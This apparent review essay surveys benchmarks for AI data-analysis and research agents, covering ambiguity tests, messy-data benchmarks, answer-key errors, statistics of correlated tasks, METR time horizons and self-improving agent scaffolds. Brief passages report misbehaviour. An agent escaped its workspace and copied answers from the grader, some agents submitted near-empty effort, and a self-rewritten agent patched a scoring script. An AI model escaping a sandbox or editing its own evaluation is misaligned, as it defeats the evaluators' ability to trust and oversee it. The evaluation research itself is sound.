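Leaving out the measure of success lowered scores less, by 0.04 to 0.09, and asking one question restored most or all of the loss. Stoisser and colleagues count silent failures in 16% to 62% of these runs, but this combines two kinds of failure. In 5% to 18% of runs, the agent built a real model for a different measure. In 8% to 49%, it hardly tried, for example by submitting the same prediction for every case. Ambiguity probably did not cause most of the second kind, since GPT-5.4 Nano gave up in this way on 49% of the tasks without a question and 46% with one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 33% in both conditions.

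The researchers also tried two sets of instructions about when to ask. Instructions that encouraged questions led agents to ask on clear tasks too, often about matters of style. Instructions that discouraged questions made agents ask less. Under these, when the measure of success was missing, GPT-5.4 never asked and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 5% of tasks. The researchers conclude that agents cannot reliably tell when to ask. This holds across the whole experiment, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came close on the tasks with two targets. With the discouraging instructions, it asked on 94% of the unclear tasks and none of the clear ones. Two columns with meaningless names may be easier to notice than a missing sentence about scoring.

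The experiment is good evidence that missing information can cause silent failures, but it cannot show how often this happens in ordinary work. Real tables rarely contain two equally predictable columns with meaningless names, and an analyst can usually look for clues in old reports. But a real question may have many more than two readings. The agents also received ideal answers to their questions, while a busy colleague might reply late or not know what the company means by the term.

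### Four properties of company data

Much of the information needed to understand a company's question is somewhere in its databases and documents. Developers have paid little attention to this need to understand the question. In *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 45 systems and found that most concentrate on exploring data and building models, and neglect understanding the business. Few work with live databases.

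In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), Ma, Shankar and colleagues introduced the Data Agent Benchmark, or DAB, which covers more of this work. They first spent about two months interviewing six companies that were building agents to answer questions about their data. The companies came from technology, finance, food services, online retail, business software and healthcare. From the interviews the researchers drew four properties that earlier benchmarks had largely left out:

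- the answer requires data from several database systems, which may use different query languages
- the databases identify the same customer or product in different ways
- some of the necessary values appear only inside free text
- the answer depends on specialist knowledge that is not in the data, such as the rule that stock volatility should use prices adjusted for splits and dividends

The companies could not have published their data, so Ma and colleagues made 17 public datasets messier. One dataset has a table of books and a table of reviews, which originally used the same identifier for each book. The researchers changed the identifiers so that the same book appears as "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in the other. They deleted the columns for publisher, language and publication date, and had GPT-4o work those facts into a text description. Finally, they put the two tables into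 different database systems.

They altered some datasets more heavily. In data on US government spending, they replaced characters in the award numbers with similar-looking ones, such as a zero with the letter O. They did this separately in each table, so the same award number can be misspelled differently in two tables. An amount of 1.5 million dollars might appear in digits, in words or as a sum of two smaller amounts.

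This method gives the builders a reliable answer key, because they can work out each answer before they spoil the data. Each dataset still took about 50 hours, and two researchers independently solved each of the 104 questions to check that it had one clear answer. The team left out open-ended questions, such as why sales are falling, because they don't have one clear answer. DAB therefore tests how agents handle untidy data but not unclear questions, which Ambig-DS tests on tidy data.

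GPT-5.5 answered 57% of DAB's questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%, averaged over five attempts per question. These figures are slightly high because the grader accepts a response that contains the right answer even if it also contains wrong information. No agent answered any of the patent questions correctly. Dates in the patent dataset take forms such as "March the 18th, 2019", and the agents' search patterns missed some of them.

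The agents also received descriptions of the databases and hints about how the researchers had altered the data. Removing these changed the scores by at most five points. Evidently, most agents could either find many of the problems themselves or not repair them even when they knew about them. In the spending data, however, agents without the hints never discovered the corrupted award numbers, did less checking and returned wrong answers.

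Ma and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the failures. It attributed 57% of the wrong answers to faulty execution, 31% to a faulty plan and 11% to choosing the wrong data. These shares are rough, because a human reviewer agreed fully with the model on only 20 of 30 runs. In one failure, an agent working with data on cancer patients searched for the text "MALE", which also matches "FEMALE", so it recorded the wrong sex without triggering an error message.

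*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) started from real company data instead. Thirty experts at Ant Group, a financial technology company, spent over 600 hours collecting 600 tasks from their business, with anonymised data. Many tasks repeated the same steps, so the researchers had a language model label the skills that each solution required. They then repeatedly picked the task that added the most new skills, which left 102 tasks. They also used a model to generate another 242 tasks on public datasets, and experts corrected the tasks.

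The Ant Group tasks keep the noise and uneven distributions of the original data. But experts refined the descriptions and wrote an evaluation method for each task, so the agent may face a clearer question than the company's staff did. Selecting tasks for variety also gives rare skills as much weight as common ones. An average score on these tasks would not show how much of Ant Group's everyday work an agent could do.

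### Following one question

Several of these problems interact in this invented example. A manager at a subscription company asks what share of active customers contacted support in March. The billing database uses customer IDs such as "C-00417", while the support database uses "cust_417".

The agent first tries to match the two columns directly and gets no results. It notices the different formats, strips the letters and zeros, and finds that most support tickets now match a customer. The status column in the billing database marks 10,000 accounts as active. Of these, 1,500 have a ticket from March, so the agent reports 15%.

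The answer looks reasonable, and the agent has repaired a problem in reaching it, but support staff sometimes typed a customer's e-mail address instead of a number, and matching those tickets adds 300 customers. A finance handbook also defines an active customer as one who has paid a bill in the last 90 days, whereas the status column shows "active" until somebody closes the account. Only 8,000 of the 10,000 accounts meet the handbook's definition.

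| Definition of an active customer | Tickets matched by number only | Tickets matched by number or e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Status column | 1,500 / 10,000 = 15% | 1,800 / 10,000 = 18% |
| Paid in the last 90 days | 900 / 8,000 = 11.25% | 1,080 / 8,000 = 13.5% |

The right answer is 13.5%. The agent's 15% is close because its two mistakes partly cancel. If it corrects only one of them, it gets 18% or 11.25%, both further from the right answer. A grader that rewards closeness would therefore give a higher score to an agent that made both mistakes than to one that made only one, and a grader that accepts only the exact answer would give all three wrong answers the same score.

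*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by also grading the steps. The benchmark uses data from private organisations and records which tables, columns and facts each question requires. One question concerns rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms identifies buildings only by number, so the agent has to consult another table to learn that the Stata building is number 32. Grading the steps lets a researcher see whether the agent missed this fact or went wrong elsewhere.

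### A simulated company

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) avoids both private data and spoiled public data by simulating a food delivery company, which handles 81 million orders in New York in 2024. The simulation draws on 34 public datasets and reports, including the city's figures on delivery fees and courier pay. Its figures per delivery are within 5% of the city's in 13 of 16 comparisons.

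The agent sees the company's records as an analyst would, in 235 tables with about 7.5 billion rows. The grader also has access to facts that the records leave out, such as which couriers stole food, so it can grade tasks for which real companies have no answer key. A real company can only label the fraud it has caught, and it never learns what would have happened if it had made a different decision.

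Many of the 210 tasks have no single reference answer for the agent to match. The agent might ban accounts, divide up a budget or make a forecast, and the grader scores the consequences. For bans, it adds up the losses from missed fraud, the income lost from honest customers and the cost of reviewing each case. The score is

100 × (1 − cost / min(cost of banning nobody, cost of banning everybody)),

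with a minimum of zero. Suppose ten of 100 accounts are fraudulent and will each cost the company $50. A review costs $2, and each honest customer brings in $20. Banning nobody costs $500, and banning everybody costs 10 × 2 + 90 × 22 = $2,000. If an agent bans eight fraudsters and five honest customers, the cost is 8 × 2 + 2 × 50 + 5 × 22 = $226, and the score is 100 × (1 − 226/500), or about 55.

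Tomitsuka and colleagues tested 14 models from September 2026. They counted a task as solved if the score was at least 95. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 34.8% of the tasks and averaged 59.5 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 28.6% and GPT-6 Astra 27.6%, and both averaged 51.8. Nine of the models averaged less than 35. The researchers discarded an early round of tests because Gemini 3.8 Flash had broken out of its workspace in three runs and copied answers from the grader. They then isolated the agents more securely and reran everything.

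One task resembles the invented question about active customers. The agent has to calculate whether discount offers paid off, separately for members and non-members of a subscription scheme. If a member's card payment fails, their benefits end seven days later, but the company doesn't cancel the contract until about three weeks after the failed payment. During the two weeks in between, the contract looks valid although the customer is no longer a member.

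The team ran this task with 47 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Only three produced the right table, while 24 mistakenly used the contract dates to decide who was a member. The more careful version of this mistake stopped counting customers once their contracts ended. It overstated the number of offers sent to members by only 0.9%, but that was enough to reverse the conclusion about one offer.

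In the three successful runs, the agents compared their definition with the orders on which customers had actually received member benefits. GPT-6.1 Sol also began with the contract dates, but started again from the payment history after finding 1,057 orders on which supposed members had received no benefit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found similar contradictions in one of its runs, but chose another wrong rule and went ahead.

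Another task shows that ambiguity still misleads newer models. The agents had to count the orders that the company turned away because kitchens were full. For January, 27 of the 47 runs answered 12,580 and the other 20 answered 1,531, but the answer key has 5,811. The prompt did not specify that the count should cover orders refused by the delivery platform, not by the restaurants. After the team clarified this, 18 runs succeeded. Tomitsuka and colleagues acknowledge that the original prompt was underspecified, so the 47 failures are better evidence of a problem with the prompt than of poor analysis by the agents.

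A longer prompt did not always help. In a task about couriers who steal orders, the average score was 8.8 with a prompt that described the scheme and suggested learning from couriers the company had already caught. It was 32.0 with a shorter prompt that left out this advice. The company's past decisions were a poor guide because 254 of the 456 suspected couriers it had left alone were thieves. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the advice may not explain the whole gap.

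The agents were also too sure of their forecasts. Of the ranges they gave, 80% should have contained the true value, but only 44.8% did. A user who relied on these ranges would have little warning that the analysis had gone wrong.

The simulated records are unusually tidy, with no abandoned tables or conflicting totals. Three consultants who advised on the design called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Tomitsuka and colleagues left such conflicts out on purpose, because they would make the right answer depend on unwritten conventions. This keeps the grading fair but removes a common reason why company data is hard to use.

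### Spider 2.0 and its answer keys

Spider 2.0 was an earlier attempt to test agents on the kind of data that companies have. In this text-to-SQL benchmark, the agent receives a question and a database and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader runs the query and compares its result with that of a reference query written by a person. On the version called Spider 2.0-Snow, the best score rose from 23.8% at its release to 96.7% by September 2026.

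Tomitsuka and colleagues argue that this rise does not mean company data work is nearly solved. At least 69% of the questions use public datasets from Google's BigQuery service, and about a quarter use small sample databases. Many of these appear in tutorials and textbooks, so a model may know them from training. At least two-thirds of the benchmark's many tables have the same columns as another table, usually because they hold the same kind of data for a different day or place. Three-quarters of the questions with a public reference query need at most two different tables. Although they were presenting a rival benchmark, anyone can check these counts in Spider's public files.

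Errors in the answer keys are a more serious problem. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) examined all 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that had a public reference query in August 2025. An AI agent looked for errors, and human experts made the final decisions. They found faults in 76 of the questions (62.8%).

For example, the reference query for a question about the weather near a certain place swapped latitude and longitude. Four date-range queries stopped at midnight at the start of the last day and so missed that day's data. Seven questions required the agent to delete quotation marks from its answer but did not mention this, so an agent that correctly followed the instructions would have failed.

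The Spider team updated the reference queries in October 2025, so these errors may no longer affect the scores. If they did, the 96.7% score would be troubling, because a system with only 18 wrong answers out of 547 would have had to match at least 58 of the 76 faulty answer keys.

Faulty answer keys can also change which agent appears to be best. Jin and Zhu checked a sample of 100 questions from BIRD, another popular text-to-SQL benchmark, and corrected 48 of them. When they retested 16 agents, CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. Others moved by as many as nine places. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

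Benchmarks made from private data can have faulty answer keys too. According to an evaluation that Tomitsuka and colleagues cite, some questions in an early release of BEAVER had an empty reference query. Some columns that should have identified each row uniquely also contained duplicates. Anonymisation can cause this kind of damage because replacing names and numbers may break the links between tables.

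### Does artificial mess predict real performance?

A benchmark could predict how agents would rank on a company's data, or it could give scores similar to the ones they would get there. Similar rankings seem more likely than similar scores, but there is little direct evidence for either.

BEAVER comes closest to providing untidy company data. Chen and colleagues obtained its 812 tables from a university's IT department, a research laboratory and a housing facility. In the revised version, the best agents used GPT-5.2 and answered 10.8% of the questions correctly, or 30.1% when given all the right tables, columns and facts as hints. Finding the relevant information is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but even with the hints, the agents failed on most questions.

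The tables are real, but the researchers constructed most of the questions. For security reasons, the organisations supplied only one month of past queries, which yielded 254 usable questions. The researchers produced the other 8,874 by recombining patterns from these queries, often into long and complicated ones. The 10.8% may therefore reflect how they built the questions as much as the untidiness of the data.

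A smaller DAB experiment also tested GPT-5.2, which answered 29% of the 54 cheapest questions, so it did poorly on both the artificially messy data and the real tables. This is weak support for DAB, since the questions and scaffolds differed. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60% in the same experiment, so GPT-5.2's result is also a poor guide to what other models could do.

Real mess may affect results differently from mess added on purpose. In DAB's spending data, the builders changed characters at random, so an agent that fails to match some records mostly loses a random part of the data. Errors in company data usually have a cause. A merger might have left one group of customers with old account numbers, and those customers might also buy different products. Leaving them out would bias the answer as well as make it less precise. In the invented example, customers who had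 stopped paying also contacted support more often, so the wrong definition of "active" inflated the result.

A company can also give an agent something that a benchmark usually lacks, which is a record of employees' past queries on similar questions. These queries show which tables the employees trust. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) describes a method that condenses such records into short reference cards for an agent. The developers first tested it on a private company benchmark and then on 300 questions from BEAVER, where the gain was smaller. On BEAVER, the cards alone did no better than the raw queries. The developers note that BEAVER lacks much of the information on everyday use that their method relies on. The sample was also too small to measure a slight improvement. Still, the result suggests that a public benchmark can underestimate a method that depends on a company's own records.

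Tests made from real workplace requests suggest that no single formula would convert benchmark scores into company performance. *AlphaEval* (2026) contains 94 tasks drawn from the requirements of systems in use. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 with the Claude Code scaffold and 53.5 with Codex. Results also varied by field, from 62 for technology research to 30 for human resources. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which has 852 tasks from one company's records of its staff working with agents, also found large differences between scaffolds.

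Tomitsuka and colleagues say that Argo-Bench, an artificial benchmark, compares agents and does not estimate how they would perform on a real company's records. Ma and colleagues warn that a good score on DAB, which is also artificial, does not mean an agent is ready for use. To test directly whether DAB results carry over to real companies, researchers could run the same agents on DAB and on questions from the six companies Ma and colleagues interviewed, then compare the agents' rankings and scores.

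### Why builders avoid private data

Test builders who avoid real company records do so mainly because they could not release them. Payroll, customer accounts and medical files are confidential, and other researchers cannot repeat a test without the data. EnterpriseClawBench withholds its full set of tasks because it contains internal conversations and documents. If such material were released, future models might train on it, and the test would lose much of its value.

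Grading is the other obstacle, because the builders would need the right answers and the company often doesn't know them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports interviews with teams in regulated industries that spent months collecting and labelling data for a single test. An insurance team learned of its agent's mistakes only through later financial losses or delays in approving patients' care. Another team had to adapt its agent so much for each client that no standard benchmark would have fitted.

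These are good reasons not to publish the data, but a company could still test agents privately. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026), a framework for testing agents that defend company networks, already supports this. A company adds its own data and expected answers, and uses the same software and criteria as the public tests. It can also run the grading models on its own computers, so no confidential information leaves the company. The framework keeps these private results out of public comparisons, so a company can add its own criteria without affecting the public scores.

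That rule makes sense for a leaderboard, but it also hides the evidence needed to judge the artificial benchmarks. A company could run ten agents on DAB and on its own questions, and publish only the two sets of scores. One comparison would prove little, since the private answer key might be as faulty as Spider's was. If several companies in different industries found that the same agents scored highest on both, buyers would have much better reason to trust the public scores.

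## How many independent tasks a benchmark contains

Even with realistic data and a correct answer key, a benchmark can provide less evidence than its number of tasks suggests. ResearchGym's 39 sub-tasks come from five papers, and all 210 Argo-Bench tasks use the records of one simulated company. Tasks that share data or methods often share pitfalls, such as the odd date formats behind the Data Agent Benchmark's patent questions. Once an agent has failed several of these questions, testing it on another adds little information, while a question about different data could still produce an unexpected result.

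### The effective number of tasks

The effective number of tasks is the number of unrelated tasks that would measure the average score equally precisely. For families of equal size, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of tasks, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation within a family. This correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between families, not from differences between tasks in the same family. If ρ is 0, the tasks in a family are no more alike than any others. If ρ is 1, they all have the same result, and each family counts as one task.

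The denominator comes from the variance of the total score. Each task adds its own variance, σ², plus ρσ² for each of the other m − 1 tasks in its family. The total therefore has a variance of nσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ), and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average. This variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for unrelated tasks, a factor called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in groups. If families differ in size, using their average size for m gives a reasonable approximation.

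Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks in four families of ten, with ρ = 0.5. An agent that solves about 85% of the tasks in some families and 15% in others would fit this value. The effective number of tasks is 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 7. If the agent solves half of the 40 tasks, the standard error is 18.5 percentage points, compared with √(0.25 / 40) = 7.9 points if the tasks were unrelated. The approximate 95% interval is 14–86% instead of 35–65%.

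| Benchmark, with ρ = 0.5 | Effective number of tasks | Standard error of a 50% score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 unrelated tasks | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 20 families of 2 | 26.7 | 9.7 points |
| 4 families of 10 | 7.3 | 18.5 points |
| 4 families of 100 | 7.9 | 17.8 points |

Adding 360 tasks to the same four families barely increases the effective number of independent tasks. That number cannot exceed 8, the number of families divided by ρ, no matter how many tasks each family contains.

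### Estimating the error from results

Builders rarely know ρ in advance. They can instead calculate a clustered standard error, which takes the correlation from the results themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for any test whose questions come in related groups. Here are invented results for two agents on four families of ten tasks:

| Family | Solved by agent A | Solved by agent B | Difference |
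|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Images | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Text | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Audio | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Total | 20 | 26 | +6 |

Agent A solved an average of five tasks per family. Its results in the four families were 4 and 3 tasks above that average and 3 and 4 below it. The squares of these gaps add up to 50. Taking the square root and dividing by the 40 tasks gives a clustered standard error of about 17.7 percentage points.

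Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three published tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The effective number of independent questions is the total number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered error to the unclustered error.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Effective number of questions |
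|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures the average score less precisely. The figures imply correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore realistic for some tests, but agents' results on long research tasks may be more or less correlated than answers about a text.

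These three tests have hundreds of groups, but with only four families, a clustered error is unreliable because it depends on four numbers. If agent A had happened to solve exactly five tasks in every family, its clustered error would have been almost zero, which is far too small for 40 pass-or-fail results. Even when families really differ and their averages follow a bell curve, the formula gives less than half the true error about one time in five.

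With four families, the formula also underestimates the variance by a quarter on average, because it measures each family's gap from the average of those same four families rather than the true average. The usual multiplier for a 95% interval, 1.96, is too small as well, and should be 3.18 for four families. After both corrections, agent A's interval is 50% plus or minus 65 points, which includes every possible score.

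Another method, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly draws whole families at random, allowing repeats, and records how much the average changes. But four families allow only 35 different combinations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that estimates from this method shifted substantially with the amount of data. Hierarchical Bayesian models were more stable, and on an agent benchmark their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

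*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software for such models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The models estimate the results for families, tasks and runs together, and move the estimate for a small family towards the overall average. For example, an agent might solve both tasks in a family of two but only half of all tasks. With ρ = 0.5, a simple version would give the family's own result two-thirds of the weight and estimate a success rate of 83% for that family. In a family of ten, the family's own result would get 91% of the weight.

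Luettgau and colleagues recommend these models even for tests with fewer than 20 results. The models make good use of scarce data, but their estimates can be stable and still wrong. They have to estimate how much families differ, and with four families that estimate depends heavily on what the researchers assumed beforehand.

### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

Running an agent again on the same tasks is easier than building new ones, but it reduces only the error from variation between runs. In Miller's analysis, the variance of an average score is (V + W/K) / n, where n is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, V is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce W/K but leave V unchanged.

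Miller considers a test whose tasks have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. These figures assume that researchers average the runs. Reporting only the best run would bias the score upwards.

*PhysDesignBench* (2026) reports three runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 16 engineering design tasks, with average scores of 0.316, 0.288 and 0.325. The agent's average on these tasks is therefore fairly repeatable, but the 48 results cover only 16 tasks, so they are weak evidence of how it would do on others. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that error bars based only on variation between runs badly understate the uncertainty.

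Repeated runs add even less if they nearly always agree. METR, a research non-profit, typically runs each AI model eight times on each of its software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of model-task pairs, either all the runs succeeded or all of them failed. They would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent and the success rate had depended only on the model and the task's length.

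Comparing two agents on the same tasks is an easier way to gain precision. In the invented results, agent B's success rate is 15 points higher than agent A's. Treating the two rates as unrelated gives this difference a standard error of about 23 points. A paired comparison instead uses the gains in the last column of the table. They average 1.5 tasks per family, and the four families differ from that average by −1.5, −0.5, +2.5 and −0.5. The squares of these differences add up to 9, so the standard error is √9 / 40, or 7.5 points.

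Pairing helps because the families that are hard for one agent are mostly hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. But it doesn't make up for having few families. After the corrections for four families, the 95% interval is 15 ± 28 points, so agent B may not be better in general. Four of its six extra successes came from the text tasks.

### METR's task families

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% probability. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. The suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks each.

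METR gave each task a weight of 1/√(family size) to stop large families from dominating this curve (METR, March 2026). A family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 4, compared with 16 if every task counted equally and 1 if every family did. METR calculates confidence intervals by resampling families, then tasks within those families, and then attempts at each task.

Removing the weighting changed the time horizons by less than 10%. The choice of tasks matters far more, and the intervals often extend from half the estimate to double it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the suite are that long, and the model had already solved most of the shorter ones.

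METR also recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so Opus 4.6's horizon went from roughly 2.4 times as long to 1.4 times as long.

Almost all of this drop came from the five tasks that METR took from RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. METR considered these scores legitimate and noted that Opus 4.6 seemed particularly good at optimisation tasks.

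METR's results list these RE-Bench tasks under separate family names, so the weighting would not have reduced their influence, even though one skill may have raised the scores on all of them. Labels based on a task's subject can miss this kind of correlation, so the number of families may overstate the number of independent tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the weights with a statistical model in which each family has its own effect on difficulty and difficulty can rise unevenly with task length. When they predicted results on families left out of the fitting, their model did better than a version of METR's method, whether they weighted tasks equally, weighted families equally or used METR's compromise. The improvement cannot be credited to the family effects alone, since a simpler model without them also beat METR's method.

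The shortage of tasks is worst at the task lengths that matter most for new models. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an earlier METR suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals.

Higher standards of reliability require many more tasks. METR (2026) estimated that measuring the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Even 300 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, or higher if the tasks weren't independent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026; latest METR revision, November) reports that these capabilities are also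 getting harder to measure.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

If extra tasks of the same kind add so little, researchers should learn more from a fixed budget by spreading it over different kinds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much more, using 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks. They measured reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. The rest is noise from the choice of benchmark, tasks and scaffold.

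Hardy and colleagues projected that one benchmark would rank models with a reliability of about 0.44, and that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise this to 0.75. Running all nine in full costs over $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

Adding more tasks of the same kind, even without limit, would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Much of the remaining noise came from scaffolds that suited some models better than others, and adding tasks does not remove that noise.

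These figures are projections from a statistical model, and they apply only if additional benchmarks are about as informative as the existing ones. Hardy and colleagues also compared their combined ranking with four outside benchmarks, and it agreed with them better than a simple average of scores did (mean rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46). This result supports their statistical method more than the projected savings, though three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

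The same nine benchmarks were much better at ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold than at ranking the underlying models, with reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 for the combinations. A company choosing between finished agents for one kind of work may therefore learn a lot from a benchmark, even if it is a poor guide to the models themselves.

### When similar tasks are better

Similar tasks are also the better choice when a claim concerns only one family. A hospital that wants an agent to classify scans does not need to test it on audio tasks. If the agent's true success rate on scan tasks is 80%, ten such tasks measure it with a standard error of 12.6 points, and 40 with a standard error of 6.3. Forty tasks from 40 different fields would hardly measure it. The hospital would still need other evidence before using the agent for other kinds of tasks, since an agent can learn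 habits that work in only one family.

Even when a benchmark has several families, the right standard error depends on whether the claim is about families in general or only the ones tested. Agent A's 50% had a clustered standard error of 17.7 points as an estimate for families in general. As an estimate for those four families alone, its standard error is 5.6 points, because differences between families no longer count as uncertainty. *PhysDesignBench* takes the narrower approach. It computes its intervals by redrawing tasks separately from its 16 design tasks and its 10 tasks that involve reimplementing existing work, keeping the proportions the same.

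Controlled experiments also need similar tasks. Stoisser and colleagues, for example, compared clear and unclear versions of the same tasks. If they had used different tasks in each condition, differences in difficulty could have hidden the effect of the missing information. Similar pairs make that effect easier to detect, but researchers need pairs from many families to learn whether it is equally large for other kinds of work.

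## Agents tuned on one kind of task

A developer who builds an agent on one family of tasks keeps whatever raises the score on that family. Suppose the tasks are prediction contests on small tables, where training a model takes seconds. The best scaffold might try hundreds of variants and average the predictions of the top twenty. On a 12-hour task where each training run takes three hours, the same agent can make only four attempts, and a scaffold built for hundreds has no good way to choose them. A model can also learn such strategies if its developers train it on successful runs from one kind of task.

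Weco AI, which sells research agents, ran into this problem with AIDE, an agent it had designed for machine-learning engineering. The company removed the parts specific to that work before using AIDE on a wider range of tasks.

### Three levels of transfer

A developer who says that an agent generalises may mean that its gains hold on new data for the same task, on new tasks of the same family, or on a different family. Suppose someone tunes an agent on the invented leaf-disease task, where adding rotated copies of the photographs helped:

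| Transfer to | Example | A habit that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| New data for the same task | The hidden leaf photographs | Keeping a version that was lucky on the validation photographs |
| A new task of the same family | Sorting chest X-rays by disease | Adding mirrored images, which put the heart on the wrong side |
| A new family | Making a database faster | Trying a larger network when the task has no network |

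A hidden test covers only new data. To test an agent on new tasks, researchers must freeze its scaffold and model and run it on problems that its developers did not use. Testing it on a new task family requires problems where different strategies work well, and researchers can disagree about whether a problem is different enough.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In September 2026, Weco published an experiment relevant to all three levels. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves the code for a given task. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold and tests the new version. If the new version does better than the best one so far, the outer agent edits it next.

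The tests came from three families. In machine-learning engineering, the agent trains a model to reach a high score. Heuristic algorithm engineering consists of problems like those in programming contests, such as finding a good solution to a puzzle with too many combinations to check. In scaffold engineering, the agent improves the prompts and code around another AI model. The grade of an agent *a* is its average score over the *T* tasks:

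g(a) = (1/T) × [r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + r_T(x_T)]

Here x_t is the solution the agent submits for task *t*, and r_t is the score of that solution on private data. The agent sees only a separate visible score while it works. Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers both the model's tokens and running the code, so an agent cannot get a better grade by spending more.

The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which the company's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. All the research agents used Gemini 3 Flash in these tests, so the gain came from the scaffold.

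The private scores protected against one kind of overfitting. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the visible scores but not on the private ones. However, the outer agent read the grades of earlier versions and tried to raise them. The system as a whole was therefore optimizing the private grade, and the 0.778 is partly luck because it is the best of many attempts. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. If the random error in a grade had a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 99 equally good versions would appear about 0.025 better than it was, which is a third of the reported rise.

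Some of the accepted changes would help on almost any task. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, so in some runs the prompts outgrew the model's context window. The final agent used short summaries instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were about seven times shorter on one outside benchmark and 40 to 50 times shorter on three others. Under a fixed budget, shorter prompts allow more experiments. The final agent also rotated between five styles of solution, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", whereas the starting agent always worked on the highest-scoring version.

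Another change was useful for only one task. The private scoring script for that task aborted all its test cases if a single case crashed, and the final agent contained a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair of a broken evaluation, which is fair, but it could raise the grade without making the agent any better at research.

### Results on outside benchmarks

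To test whether the gains were specific to the selection tasks, the team ran four agents on benchmarks it had not used in the run. These were the recommended subset of 10 programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, 22 MLE-bench tasks, all 18 FML-bench tasks, and one task based on WeatherBench 2, in which the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model. Higher scores are better, and ± figures are standard errors.

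| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | FML-bench | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
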